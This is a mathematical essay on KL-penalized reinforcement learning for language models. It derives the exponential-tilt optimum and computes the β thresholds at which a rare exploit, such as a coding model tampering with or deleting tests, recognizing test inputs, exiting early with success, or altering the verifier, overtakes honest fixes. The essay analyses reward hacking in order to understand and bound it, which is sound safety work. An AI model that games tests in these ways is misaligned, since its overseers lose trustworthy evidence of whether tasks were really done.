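# KL-regularized optimal policies and the reward threshold at which a rare exploit takes over

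## The KL penalty and the policy it makes optimal

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure assigns the response a number (the reward), and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers usually do this late in training, on a model that already writes fluently, and many subtract from the reward a penalty for moving far from that starting model. The penalty is usually a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another.

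The KL-penalized training problem has an exact solution. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. For a given β, we can therefore calculate how often the optimal policy cheats from how often the starting model cheats and how much extra reward cheating gets.

### A coding model and its tests

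Developers build many coding tasks for training from public software repositories. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes one way to do this. Developers take a bug report and its fix, roll the repository back to before the fix, give the model the report, and run hidden tests on the resulting code. The tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, so a pass serves as a proxy for a correct fix and earns the reward.

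Gui's examples of other ways to pass are changing or deleting the tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, and making the program exit early with a success status. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds tampering with the verifier itself and recovering the original fix from leaked repository data. Each is an exploit, meaning a class of responses that earns reward without doing the intended task. This behaviour is commonly called reward hacking. The training update depends only on the score, so it strengthens an exploit exactly as it would a real fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, warns that scores can then rise while task performance does not, and mentions a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments.

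One way to watch for exploits is to keep two graders. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on programming-contest problems, rewarded them according to a leaky grader, and used a strict grader only for auditing. A submission that passes the leaky grader but fails the strict one has probably earned its reward by an exploit.

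The running example is a coding model that can either solve the task or tamper with its tests. For a fixed prompt, y is a response and r(y) is its reward. The policy π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to y, and ρ(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to y. The reference model is the fixed model that the KL penalty compares the policy against, usually the model at the start of training. The base rate p is the total probability that the reference model gives to the exploit class, which here is the set of responses that tamper with the tests. If the reference model tampers in about 1 in 100 attempts at this prompt, p is about 0.01.

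### What the penalty measures

The KL divergence from policy to reference is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses. In words: draw a response from the policy, take the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, take the natural logarithm, and average over many draws. The unit is the nat. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. A policy that always gives one particular response, which the reference model gives one time in a hundred, has a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats.

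The direction of the KL divergence matters because the average runs over the policy's own responses. The penalty is large if the policy concentrates on responses the reference model rarely writes, and infinite if it writes one the reference model never writes. The penalty for dropping responses is small. A policy that drops half of the reference model's probability mass and keeps the other half in its old proportions has a KL divergence of only ln 2, about 0.7 nats.

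Practitioners estimate the divergence from samples because they can't sum over every possible response. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, describes the method as generating text from the policy, computing each token's log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, and adding up the differences.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives an early and influential rationale for the KL penalty. It describes training GPT-2 against a reward model fitted to human choices, with a penalty that kept the output varied and kept the policy within the range where the reward model was still valid. In tasks where people judged only the style, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic. Keeping the policy within the reward model's valid range is the purpose that bears on exploits.

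Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on whatever scores highest. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that it happens even when the reward is perfectly accurate. If tampering outscores the honest fix by any margin, the coding model's unpenalized optimum is to tamper every time, whether the starting model tampered once in ten attempts or once in ten million. The KL penalty makes the optimal policy depend on that base rate as well as on the reward.

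### The objective and its solution

The penalized objective, for one prompt, is expected reward minus β times the divergence:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖ρ), with y drawn from π.

So β is a price: each nat of departure costs β units of reward. (Notation varies. Several papers write the weight as 1/β, so that their β grows as the penalty weakens.)

Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they merge into one:

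J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ].

Now take out a factor of −β, and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β):

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

This is nearly a KL divergence. The one thing wrong with it is that the quantity in the square brackets does not add up to 1 over all responses, so it is not a probability distribution. Call its total Z:

Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β).

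Dividing by Z repairs the problem and defines a proper distribution, the exponential tilt:

τ(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The bracket equals Z·τ(y). Substituting that, and using the fact that the policy's probabilities add up to 1, lets ln Z come out of the sum:

J(π) = β ln Z − β·KL(π‖τ).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, since a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and τ are the same distribution. The tilt is therefore the only optimum.

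The whole argument depends on the KL divergence being non-negative. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. If we set x = τ(y)/π(y) and average over the policy π, the average of ln(τ/π) is at most the average of τ/π − 1, which is at most zero. The average of ln(τ/π) is minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

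Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) give essentially this proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that a family of related results follows from the same inequality without calculus. The other common derivation, used in *Learning When to Think* (2026), differentiates the objective with respect to each response's probability, uses a Lagrange multiplier to hold the total probability at 1, and solves the resulting equations. This gives the same formula but shows only that it is a stationary point, so a further argument is needed to show that it is a maximum.

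Unlike the multiplier, the rewriting also shows that any policy π falls short of the best attainable value by exactly β·KL(π‖τ). Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore equivalent to minimizing the divergence to the tilt, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also notes. The reward, the reference model and β determine this target before training begins. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that its form follows from the objective and does not depend on the training algorithm.

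Z is the reference model's average of exp(reward/β), and β ln Z is the highest value the objective can reach. That value always lies between the reference model's mean reward and the largest available reward. It is close to the mean when β is large and approaches the maximum as β shrinks. The derivation needs Z to be finite, which Dymetman notes is automatic when the set of responses is finite or the reward has an upper bound. Both conditions hold for a coding model with a length limit and a test score as its reward. Z is still hard to compute because it sums over every possible response.

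### The log-odds rule

Fortunately most questions do not need Z. Take two responses a and b and divide their probabilities under the tilt. The same Z sits under both, so it cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

ln( τ(a)/τ(b) ) = ln( ρ(a)/ρ(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β.

The log-odds between two responses under the optimal policy are their log-odds under the reference model plus their reward difference divided by β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of lost diversity on this rule and covers two special cases. If two responses earn the same reward, their odds are the same as under the reference model, at every β. If the reference model gives them equal probability, even a small reward difference can make one far more probable. With a gap of 0.1 and β at 0.001, a value the paper describes as commonly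 used, the higher-reward response becomes more than 10^43 times as probable as the other.

That second case is harmless when the reward ranks responses correctly. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, applies the rule to a proxy reward that ranks them incorrectly. If the proxy scores the worse of two samples higher, and the reference model gives both the same probability, the optimal policy gives the worse one a higher probability.

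The optimal policy depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For example, rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure give the same optimum as rewards of 0 and −1. Multiplying every reward by ten, however, has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

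The rule carries over from single responses to classes. There are countless ways to tamper with a test suite, and if they all earn the same reward, the tilt multiplies each of them by the same factor and therefore multiplies their total by that factor. Suppose, in the simplest case, that every response is either an exploit or honest, with one reward for each class. Write Δ for the reward advantage, the exploit's reward minus the honest reward, and L for the log-improbability, ln((1−p)/p), the log-odds against the exploit under the reference model. Then the log-odds of the exploit under the optimal policy are

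Δ/β − L,

and takeover, the point at which the exploit becomes more probable than honest behaviour, comes when this expression passes zero.

### Three responses, with numbers

Suppose the coding model can do three things on some prompt, and the reward is the share of hidden tests that pass. The reference model fails outright 60% of the time and scores 0. It writes an honest fix 39% of the time and scores 0.8, because the fix misses a few edge cases. The other 1% of the time, it tampers with the tests and scores 1.

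When β = 0.1, the factor exp(reward/β) is 1 for the failure, e^8 (about 2,981) for the honest fix, and e^10 (about 22,026) for tampering. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives weights of 0.6, 1,162.6 and 220.3. The weights sum to Z, about 1,383, and dividing each by Z gives the probabilities in the β = 0.1 row below. The other rows come from the same calculation with different values of β.

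| Policy | Failed attempt | Honest fix | Tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 40.1% | 58.1% | 1.8% |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 2.6% | 91.1% | 6.3% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.04% | 84.0% | 15.9% |
| Optimum, β = 0.05 | under 0.01% | 41.7% | 58.3% |

With the log-odds rule, we can compare tampering with the honest fix without computing Z. The reference log-odds of tampering are ln(0.01/0.39), or about −3.66. At β = 0.1, tampering's reward advantage of 0.2 adds 2, which gives −1.66, or odds of about 0.19 to 1. At β = 0.05, it adds 4, and tampering becomes more likely than the honest fix, with odds of about 1.4 to 1.

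Weakening the penalty helps at first. As β falls from 1 to 0.2, the honest fix's share grows substantially, almost entirely by replacing failed attempts, and tampering's share stays small. Below β = 0.2, there are no failed attempts left to replace, so tampering can grow only by replacing the honest fix. Average reward rises throughout the table, so it would not reveal this shift on its own.

At β = 0.1, a policy that always writes the honest fix gets a reward of 0.8. Its divergence from the reference model is ln(1/0.39), or 0.94 nats, so its value under the objective is 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.706. The tilt, which tampers about one time in six, reaches 0.723. The difference, 0.017, is β times the divergence from the honest policy to the tilt, as the derivation requires. The tampering therefore comes from the objective and not from poor training, and under this reward, removing it would lower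 the objective's value.

### The Bayesian reading

The tilt has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true) and rescales the results to get the posterior. Korbak and colleagues interpret the penalized objective this way, with the reference model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the likelihood, and the tilt as the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the closest one.

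We can sample exactly from the tilted distribution by drawing responses from the reference model and accepting each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest available reward. In the example at β = 0.1, ten thousand draws contain about 100 cases of tampering, all of which are accepted. The 3,900 honest fixes are each accepted with probability e^−2, about 0.135, which leaves about 528. Fewer than one of the 6,000 failures is expected to be accepted. Tampering therefore makes up 100 of about 628 accepted responses, which is the 15.9% in the table.

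In Bayesian terms, the log-odds rule is that posterior log-odds equal prior log-odds plus the weight of evidence. A reward advantage of Δ counts as Δ/β nats of evidence for the exploit, which must exceed the L nats of prior evidence against it.

Korbak and colleagues value this reading most for separating two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the right one. An exploit that dominates the tilt is a failure of the first kind, and a better optimizer would make it worse. They acknowledge that the reading offers little guidance on choosing β and does not explain why reward in training runs grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. Calling the reward "evidence" also does not make it reliable, since a passing test suite counts in favour of a response even if the response rewrote the suite.

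### Where the formula comes from

This mathematics predates language models. In probability theory, the Gibbs variational principle states that the tilt attains the maximum. In statistical physics, the same tilt is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with β as temperature and reward as negative energy. Dymetman traces the formula through control theory and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in the 2000s, and says that work on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

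*Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010), a robotics-oriented paper, derives a similar policy. It maximizes reward under a fixed limit on divergence from the old behaviour, instead of subtracting a penalty for each nat of divergence. The solution multiplies the old probability of an action by exp(δ/η), where δ is the Bellman error (the immediate reward plus the change in expected future reward) and the optimization determines η from the limit. For a one-shot response, δ reduces to the reward minus a constant, and η takes the place of β. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) compares the constraint with an added penalty and concludes that the difference amounts to a change in learning rate.

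Ziegler and colleagues already wrote down the tilt for a language model in 2019, as a yardstick for their trained policies. Four years later Rafailov and colleagues turned it into a training method by solving it for the reward:

r(y) = β ln( τ(y)/ρ(y) ) + β ln Z.

In a standard model of human preference, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. The ln Z term cancels in that difference, as it does in the log-odds rule. Direct preference optimization uses this cancellation to fit the policy to pairs of preferred and rejected responses with an ordinary classification loss and no reinforcement learning loop.

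### What the formula assumes

The derivation is exact, but the policy it gives is guaranteed to be optimal only for the problem as stated. The derivation makes four assumptions.

- The reward is fixed. If developers retrain a reward model or patch a test suite halfway through, the tilt changes with it.
- The reference model is fixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) works out what happens when developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy: each round multiplies in another factor of exp(reward/β), so k rounds, each solved exactly, end at the optimum for a penalty of β/k.
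- Optimization is exact. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) accordingly calls the tilt an idealized form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their policies and the estimated optimum after two million training samples, and further training largely closed it.
- The policy can take any shape on each prompt, independently of every other prompt. A real network shares its weights across prompts, and Korbak and colleagues note that the tilt may lie outside the set of distributions the network can represent.

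How far real training departs from these assumptions is an empirical question. The formula also only reweights behaviors that have positive probability under the reference model, so an exploit with a base rate of exactly zero stays at zero however high its reward.

There also has to be a penalty, and practice is divided on whether to use one. Recent training of tool-using agents has been moving away from it. Lambert reports that GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. In tests for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe uses β = 0. By contrast, the open-source training code open-instruct keeps a constant β of 0.05. Lambert attributes the shift partly to rewards from automatic checks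 being much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. That may well be true on average, but test tampering is a way of over-optimizing an automatic check.

As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses and keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy. When β is exactly zero, every distribution over those responses is optimal, so the one a training run reaches depends on the path it takes.

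## The reward advantage at which a rare exploit overtakes honest behaviour

In the two-class case, where the exploit's log-odds under the optimal policy are Δ/β − L, takeover happens when

Δ/β > L,

and the critical β is Δ/L. The same inequality can be solved for the other quantities. At a given β, an exploit with log-improbability L needs an advantage of more than βL. An exploit with a given advantage takes over if its base rate exceeds 1/(1 + exp(Δ/β)), which for small β is very nearly exp(−Δ/β).

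Suppose the coding model faces a bug it cannot fix, so every honest attempt scores 0. Tampering with the tests scores 1, and the reference model tampers once in a million attempts. Then L = ln 999,999, or 13.8, and the critical β is 1/13.8, or 0.072. At β = 0.08 the optimal policy tampers in 21% of attempts, and at β = 0.06 in 95%. (The advantage of 1 depends on honest attempts failing. Against an honest fix that also scores 1, tampering has no advantage at all.)

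The critical β is proportional to the reward advantage but depends on the exploit's rarity only through a logarithm. If the reference model tampered once in a billion attempts instead of once in a million, L would rise to 20.7 and the critical β would fall only to 0.048. Halving the reward advantage lowers the critical β to 0.036, and the base rate would have to fall to one in a trillion to have the same effect.

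GX-Chen and colleagues state that two individual responses are equally probable under the optimal policy when the rarer one's reward advantage equals β times the gap between their reference log-probabilities. They illustrate this on a small artificial problem with two high-reward regions, or modes. One mode earns 0.75 and has a reference log-probability of about −4.05, while the other earns 1.0 but is 6.7 times rarer, with a log-probability of about −5.95. The optimal policy should therefore start to prefer the rarer mode when β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. When they optimized policies at several values of β, the preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10. This checks the algebra on a problem small enough to solve completely, but it is not evidence about large models.

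The paper addresses the reverse of reward hacking, where training neglects a rare but good answer. It uses the equality condition to design a reward that raises the score of each rare good answer by exactly the amount needed to make it as probable as a common good one. The formula applies to both problems because it doesn't depend on whether the rare response deserves its score.

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) give the same condition: for a rare behaviour to overtake a common one, its reward advantage, divided by β, must offset its lower log-probability under the base model. They use this to explain sudden changes in behaviour during training, since probability can move rapidly to previously unlikely behaviour when the reward gap or β crosses the threshold. They call this elicitation because training only reweights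 what the model could already produce. Because a language model gives some probability to almost any string of tokens, they apply the term only to behaviours in the model's "accessible support", which are those it can produce within a finite budget of sampling and search.

### Published values of β

Many recipes use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common β when rewards come from automatic checks, and uses β = 1 only as a stress test. *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026), which trains models to classify security weaknesses in Python code, starts from 0.04 and gets better results at 0.02. *In-Context VLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, uses 0.01. The model's accuracy is fairly flat from 0.005 to 0.02 and drops outside that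 range. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares β values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 against training without the penalty, and finds that a larger β better preserves the model's fit to its earlier training data.

Training for reasoning and search often uses a smaller KL coefficient. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter model, and *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) uses the same value for agents that call a search engine. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) uses 0.001 to train its planner and 0.005 to train the model that writes the answer. *Through the Valley* (2025) uses 0.0001, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

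Some recipes omit the KL penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) and *AGPO* (2026) both tested coefficients up to 0.001, found small differences, and used zero. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists a coefficient of zero for all three of its GRPO recipes.

The table gives the base rate above which an exploit takes over in the optimum, on the assumption that Δ = 1.

| β | Base rate needed for takeover at Δ = 1 | Where the value appears |
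| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27 | Stress test in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* |
| 0.1 | 4.5 × 10^−5 | Strongest penalty in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* |
| 0.04 | 1.4 × 10^−11 | Starting value in *From Evaluation to Optimisation* |
| 0.02 | 2 × 10^−22 | Lowered value in the same paper |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10^−44 | *In-Context VLA* |
| 0.005 | about 10^−87 | Answer-writing model in *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* |
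| 0.001 | about 10^−434 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| 0.0001 | about 10^−4343 | *Through the Valley* |

Suppose a model gives each token in a particular 1,000-token text a probability of 1/e, or about 37%. The whole text then has a probability of about 10^−434. At β = 0.001, an exploit class this improbable would be as likely as honest behaviour under the optimal policy if its reward were about 1 higher.

At most of these settings, then, the penalty does almost nothing to keep an exploit with an advantage of 1 out of the optimal policy. A training run may still miss the exploit, because an algorithm that learns from its own samples has to sample it first. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a worst-case lower bound on the number of samples an algorithm must draw from the model. The bound grows with the smaller of the coverage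 coefficient and exp(R_max/β), where rewards run from 0 to R_max. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises any response's probability over the reference model. If an exploit consists of a single response with a base rate of 10^−22 and makes up half of the optimal policy, the coverage coefficient is at least 5 × 10^21, which is more samples than any training run draws.

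### Why β needs a reward scale

Few of these recipes have a known Δ for any exploit, and the β column can't be interpreted without one. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a coefficient of 0.04 on test scores from 0 to 100 is as weak as 0.0004 on scores from 0 to 1.

GRPO usually standardizes rewards by subtracting the average reward of a group of responses and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a prompt are honest and get the same score, and the other tampers and gets a higher score. After standardization the gap is about 4, whether it was 1 or 0.001 before. When tampering and honest attempts are equally common, the gap is 2, so for large groups with only these two scores, the crossing point moves to β = 2/L, which is 0.145 for the one-in-a-million exploit. Reducing the raw advantage then gives no protection unless it reaches zero.

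*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, quotes a fixed-point equation for GRPO in which the shift in log-odds is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the pass/fail reward. The equation fitted the paper's data worse than a constant shift did, so the doubling is a property of the idealized algorithm and may not appear in a real run.

β can also change during training. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) standardizes rewards within each batch and adjusts β automatically, multiplying it by 1.5 when the divergence is well above a target and dividing by 1.5 when it is well below. The limits are 0.02 and 0.15. For an exploit whose standardized advantage is 1, the base rate needed for takeover is about 1 in 800 at the upper limit and 2 × 10^−22 at the lower one. The schedule alone could carry an exploit across the threshold.

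The penalty also depends on how the code combines the divergence over tokens. The derivation uses the sum over the whole response. If a trainer subtracts the per-token average from the reward instead, a 2,000-token response incurs one two-thousandth of the penalty. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) tried both with a KL term in the reward and a coefficient of 0.25. With the average, training looked almost the same as without the term. With the sum, the penalty varied widely with response length, and training became unstable and ended early.

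The nominal β may not describe the policy that training reaches. In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for eight rounds on two small decision tasks, replacing the reference model after each round. If every round had reached its optimum, the starting β of 0.375 would have been equivalent to 0.047 by the end. The measured behaviour instead matched a β of roughly 0.14 in one task and 0.16 in the other. Song and Zhu attribute the difference to the limited number of updates and samples. If the same held for an exploit with Δ = 1, it would need a base rate of around one in a thousand to take over, rather than the one in two billion implied by a β of 0.047.

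Changing the reference model during training has the opposite effect. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced its reference every 400 steps, so the published KL coefficient of 0.001 overstates how strongly the penalty held the final policy to its starting point.

### When rewards vary within a class

Honest attempts rarely all earn the same reward. Some fix the bug, some pass half the tests and some do not compile. The tilt gives a class of responses a total weight equal to its reference probability times the average of exp(reward/β) over the class, with the average taken in the reference model's proportions. Write A_E for that average over exploits and A_H for the average over honest responses. Takeover happens when

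ln p + ln A_E > ln(1−p) + ln A_H.

Multiplying through by β makes this look like the two-class rule again:

β ln A_E − β ln A_H > βL.

The quantity β ln A acts as the effective reward of a class, because the class would have the same weight if every member earned exactly that reward.

Song and Zhu explain the simple rule using the chain rule for KL divergence, which splits the divergence into a part between classes and a part within them. If all members of a class have the same reward, changing their proportions adds to the penalty without increasing the reward, so the optimal policy keeps those proportions unchanged. When rewards vary within a class, the optimal policy also shifts probability towards the members with higher rewards. The effective reward of a class is the most reward the policy can get from it after subtracting the penalty for that shift.

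As β shrinks, the effective reward rises from the average reward of the class towards its highest reward, just as β ln Z does for all responses.

Using the average honest reward can therefore give a badly wrong threshold. In the earlier example with three responses, failed attempts lower the average honest reward to 0.315, so tampering, which has a base rate of 1%, seems to have an advantage of 0.685. With L = ln 99 ≈ 4.6, the two-class formula gives a critical β of 0.149, but the optimal policy tampers only about 9% of the time at that β. The true crossing is at β = 0.055, where failed attempts have almost no probability and the relevant honest reward is the 0.8 earned by fixes.

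### Normally distributed honest rewards

Suppose honest rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ under the reference model, and measure Δ from their mean. All exploits still earn the same reward. The average of exp(reward/β) over a normal distribution has a simple form, and relative to a class whose members all earn the mean, it adds σ²/(2β²) to the log-weight of honest behaviour. The condition for takeover becomes

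Δ/β − σ²/(2β²) > L.

The first term grows like 1/β and the second like 1/β², so as the penalty weakens, the second eventually wins. Takeover, if it happens at all, happens only in a band of β values. For the one-in-a-million exploit with Δ = 1, the bands are:

| σ of honest rewards | Takeover begins below β = | Takeover ends below β = |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.072 | never |
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.0013 |
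| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.0054 |
| 0.15 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | no takeover | no takeover |

The left-hand side of the condition is largest at β = σ²/Δ, where it equals Δ²/(2σ²). An exploit can take over at some β only if that maximum exceeds L, so Δ must be more than √(2L) standard deviations. For L = 13.8, that is about 5.3. With σ = 0.2, Δ is only 5 standard deviations, and the exploit's share of the optimal policy peaks at 21%, when β = 0.04.

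A very weak penalty helps honest behaviour because a normal distribution has no upper limit, so a few honest responses earn more reward than the exploit does. These responses are extraordinarily rare under the reference model, but a weak penalty lets the policy make them much more likely. In general, lowering β raises the exploit's odds only while the exploit's reward is above the average reward of the tilted policy's honest responses. For normal rewards, the tilt raises that average by σ²/β. With σ = 0.15, the average reaches the exploit's reward at β = 0.0225, and lowering β further reduces the exploit's odds.

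I would not rely on the lower edge of the band. At σ = 0.15 and β = 0.014, the optimal policy's honest responses earn on average 1.6 more than the reference model's, which is nearly 11 standard deviations. The reference model writes an honest response that good fewer than once in 10^26 attempts, and I see no reason to expect real rewards to stay normally distributed that far out. Many rewards also have a ceiling. If tampering earns the maximum test score and no honest response on that prompt reaches it, the exploit takes over at every sufficiently small β. The upper edge is more reliable. At β = 0.058, the honest average rises by only 2.6 standard deviations, to a level that about one in 200 of the reference model's honest responses reaches.

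### A guarantee for bounded rewards

All of these thresholds require some knowledge of what honest responses and exploits earn. A cruder result needs only the base rate and the reward range, meaning the highest possible reward minus the lowest. Under the tilt, each response's reference probability gets multiplied by exp(r/β)/Z. The numerator is at most exp(r_max/β). Z is an average of such terms, so it is at least exp(r_min/β). Hence

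exploit's share of the optimum ≤ p × exp(reward range/β).

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* shows that with pass/fail rewards, neither the probability of a response nor the pass rate can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/β). The bound holds for any mixture of rewards within the two classes, and for unforeseen exploits whose combined base rate is at most p.

The bound implies that an exploit's share stays below s if β is at least the reward range divided by ln(s/p), where p is the exploit's base rate. With a reward range of 1 and a base rate of one in a million, a β of about 0.109 or more keeps the share below 1%. At β = 0.04, the bound guarantees the same limit only if the base rate is below 1.4 × 10^−13. At β = 0.001, the bound is useless for any base rate that could matter.

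The bound is often loose even at moderate β. In the three-response example at β = 0.2, it is 148%, while the true share of tampering is 6.3%. Knowing the reference model's mean reward gives a tighter bound, because Z is at least exp(mean reward/β). The exponent then uses only the gap between the highest reward and the mean, which lowers the bound in the example to 30%.

The guarantee applies to the optimum, and a training run may not follow the tilt on the way there. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* compared an image generator before and after KL-penalized training on 398 prompts. Fitting a single shift to all the prompts gave an increase of 1.80 in the log-odds of a correct image, which multiplies the odds by about six. An exact tilt with pass/fail rewards gives every prompt the same shift, but the measured shifts varied widely and were larger where the original model was weak. This is not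 a direct test of the bound, because the training used a graded reward, applied the penalty at each step of image generation and stopped before the optimum. The result is still a reason for caution in assuming that rare behaviour grows no faster than common behaviour.

The bound also assumes that the policy controls everything random in the response. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, notes that this holds for plain text generation, where each new token is added to the text so far. With rewards of up to 1 per step over H steps, no complete sequence becomes more than exp(H/β) times as probable as under the reference policy. The argument fails when the environment responds randomly, as it may when an agent calls an unreliable server. The policy can change the probabilities of its own actions but not those of the server's replies. It may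 strongly favour an action that usually earns a high reward and then get an unlucky reply, so the resulting sequence can gain more probability than its final reward would justify.

Liu proves a replacement bound for discounted problems with effective horizon H. If an event has probability P under the optimal policy, its probability under the reference policy is at least exp(−c₁H/β) × P^(1 + c₂H/β), where c₁ and c₂ are constants. An exploit takes over when P reaches one half, and its log-improbability under the reference policy is then at most a constant times H/β, plus ln 2. A large enough β therefore still rules out takeover by a rare exploit, though how large it must be depends on c₁ and c₂.

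## Exploits that pay no more than an honest success

Many coding tasks give a reward of 1 to a response that passes every test and 0 to any other. Tampering with the tests and fixing the bug earn the same reward, so the threshold for unequal rewards does not apply to them.

By the log-odds rule, the odds between two passing responses stay the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one of two equally rewarded answers started out 15 times as probable as the other and was still 15 times as probable after training.

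From here on, p counts only exploits that pass, and s is the reference model's total probability of an honest success. When exploits and honest successes earn the same reward, their ratio under the optimal policy is always p to s. Standardizing the rewards or replacing the reference model with the current policy can move the threshold for unequal rewards, but neither changes this ratio when the rewards are equal.

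An exploit and an honest success keep their relative odds from the reference policy only if their rewards are exactly equal. At β = 0.001, a bonus of 0.007 for shorter answers multiplies the odds in favour of a shorter exploit by e^7, or about 1,100.

### The exploit's limiting share

The penalty still controls how often the policy fails. Dividing the exploit's weight by the total weight of all responses gives its probability under the optimal policy:

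p·exp(1/β) / [ 1 − p − s + (p + s)·exp(1/β) ].

As β approaches zero, the exponential terms outgrow the rest and the expression approaches

p / (p + s).

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the general form of this limit, in which the optimal policy converges to the reference model conditioned on passing. Of all the policies that always pass, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. Sampling from it is equivalent to drawing responses from the reference model until one passes, and p/(p + s) is the chance that the passing response is an exploit.

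Suppose the reference model successfully tampers with the tests once in 1,000 attempts on each of two prompts, one hard and one easy. It solves the hard prompt honestly once in 10,000 attempts and the easy prompt once in five.

| Policy | Hard: tampering | Hard: honest success | Hard: failure | Easy: tampering | Easy: honest success | Easy: failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 20% | 79.9% |
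| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.27% | 0.03% | 99.7% | 0.20% | 40.4% | 59.4% |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 12.8% | 1.3% | 86.0% | 0.48% | 96.9% | 2.6% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 87.3% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0.50% | 99.5% | 0.02% |
| Limit as β → 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 0.50% | 99.5% | 0% |

In every row, tampering is ten times as common as honest success on the hard prompt and one two-hundredth as common on the easy one. A strong penalty limits tampering on the hard prompt only by leaving nearly all the failures in place, and it reduces honest success by the same factor.

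Takeover requires the exploit to be more probable than honest successes and honest failures combined, which means

(p − s)·exp(1/β) > 1 − p − s.

If p is no larger than s, the left side is never positive and takeover never happens, however weak the penalty. If p is larger, takeover happens below a critical β, which is 0.143 for the hard prompt. With no honest successes, the critical β would be 0.145, so rare honest successes barely lower it.

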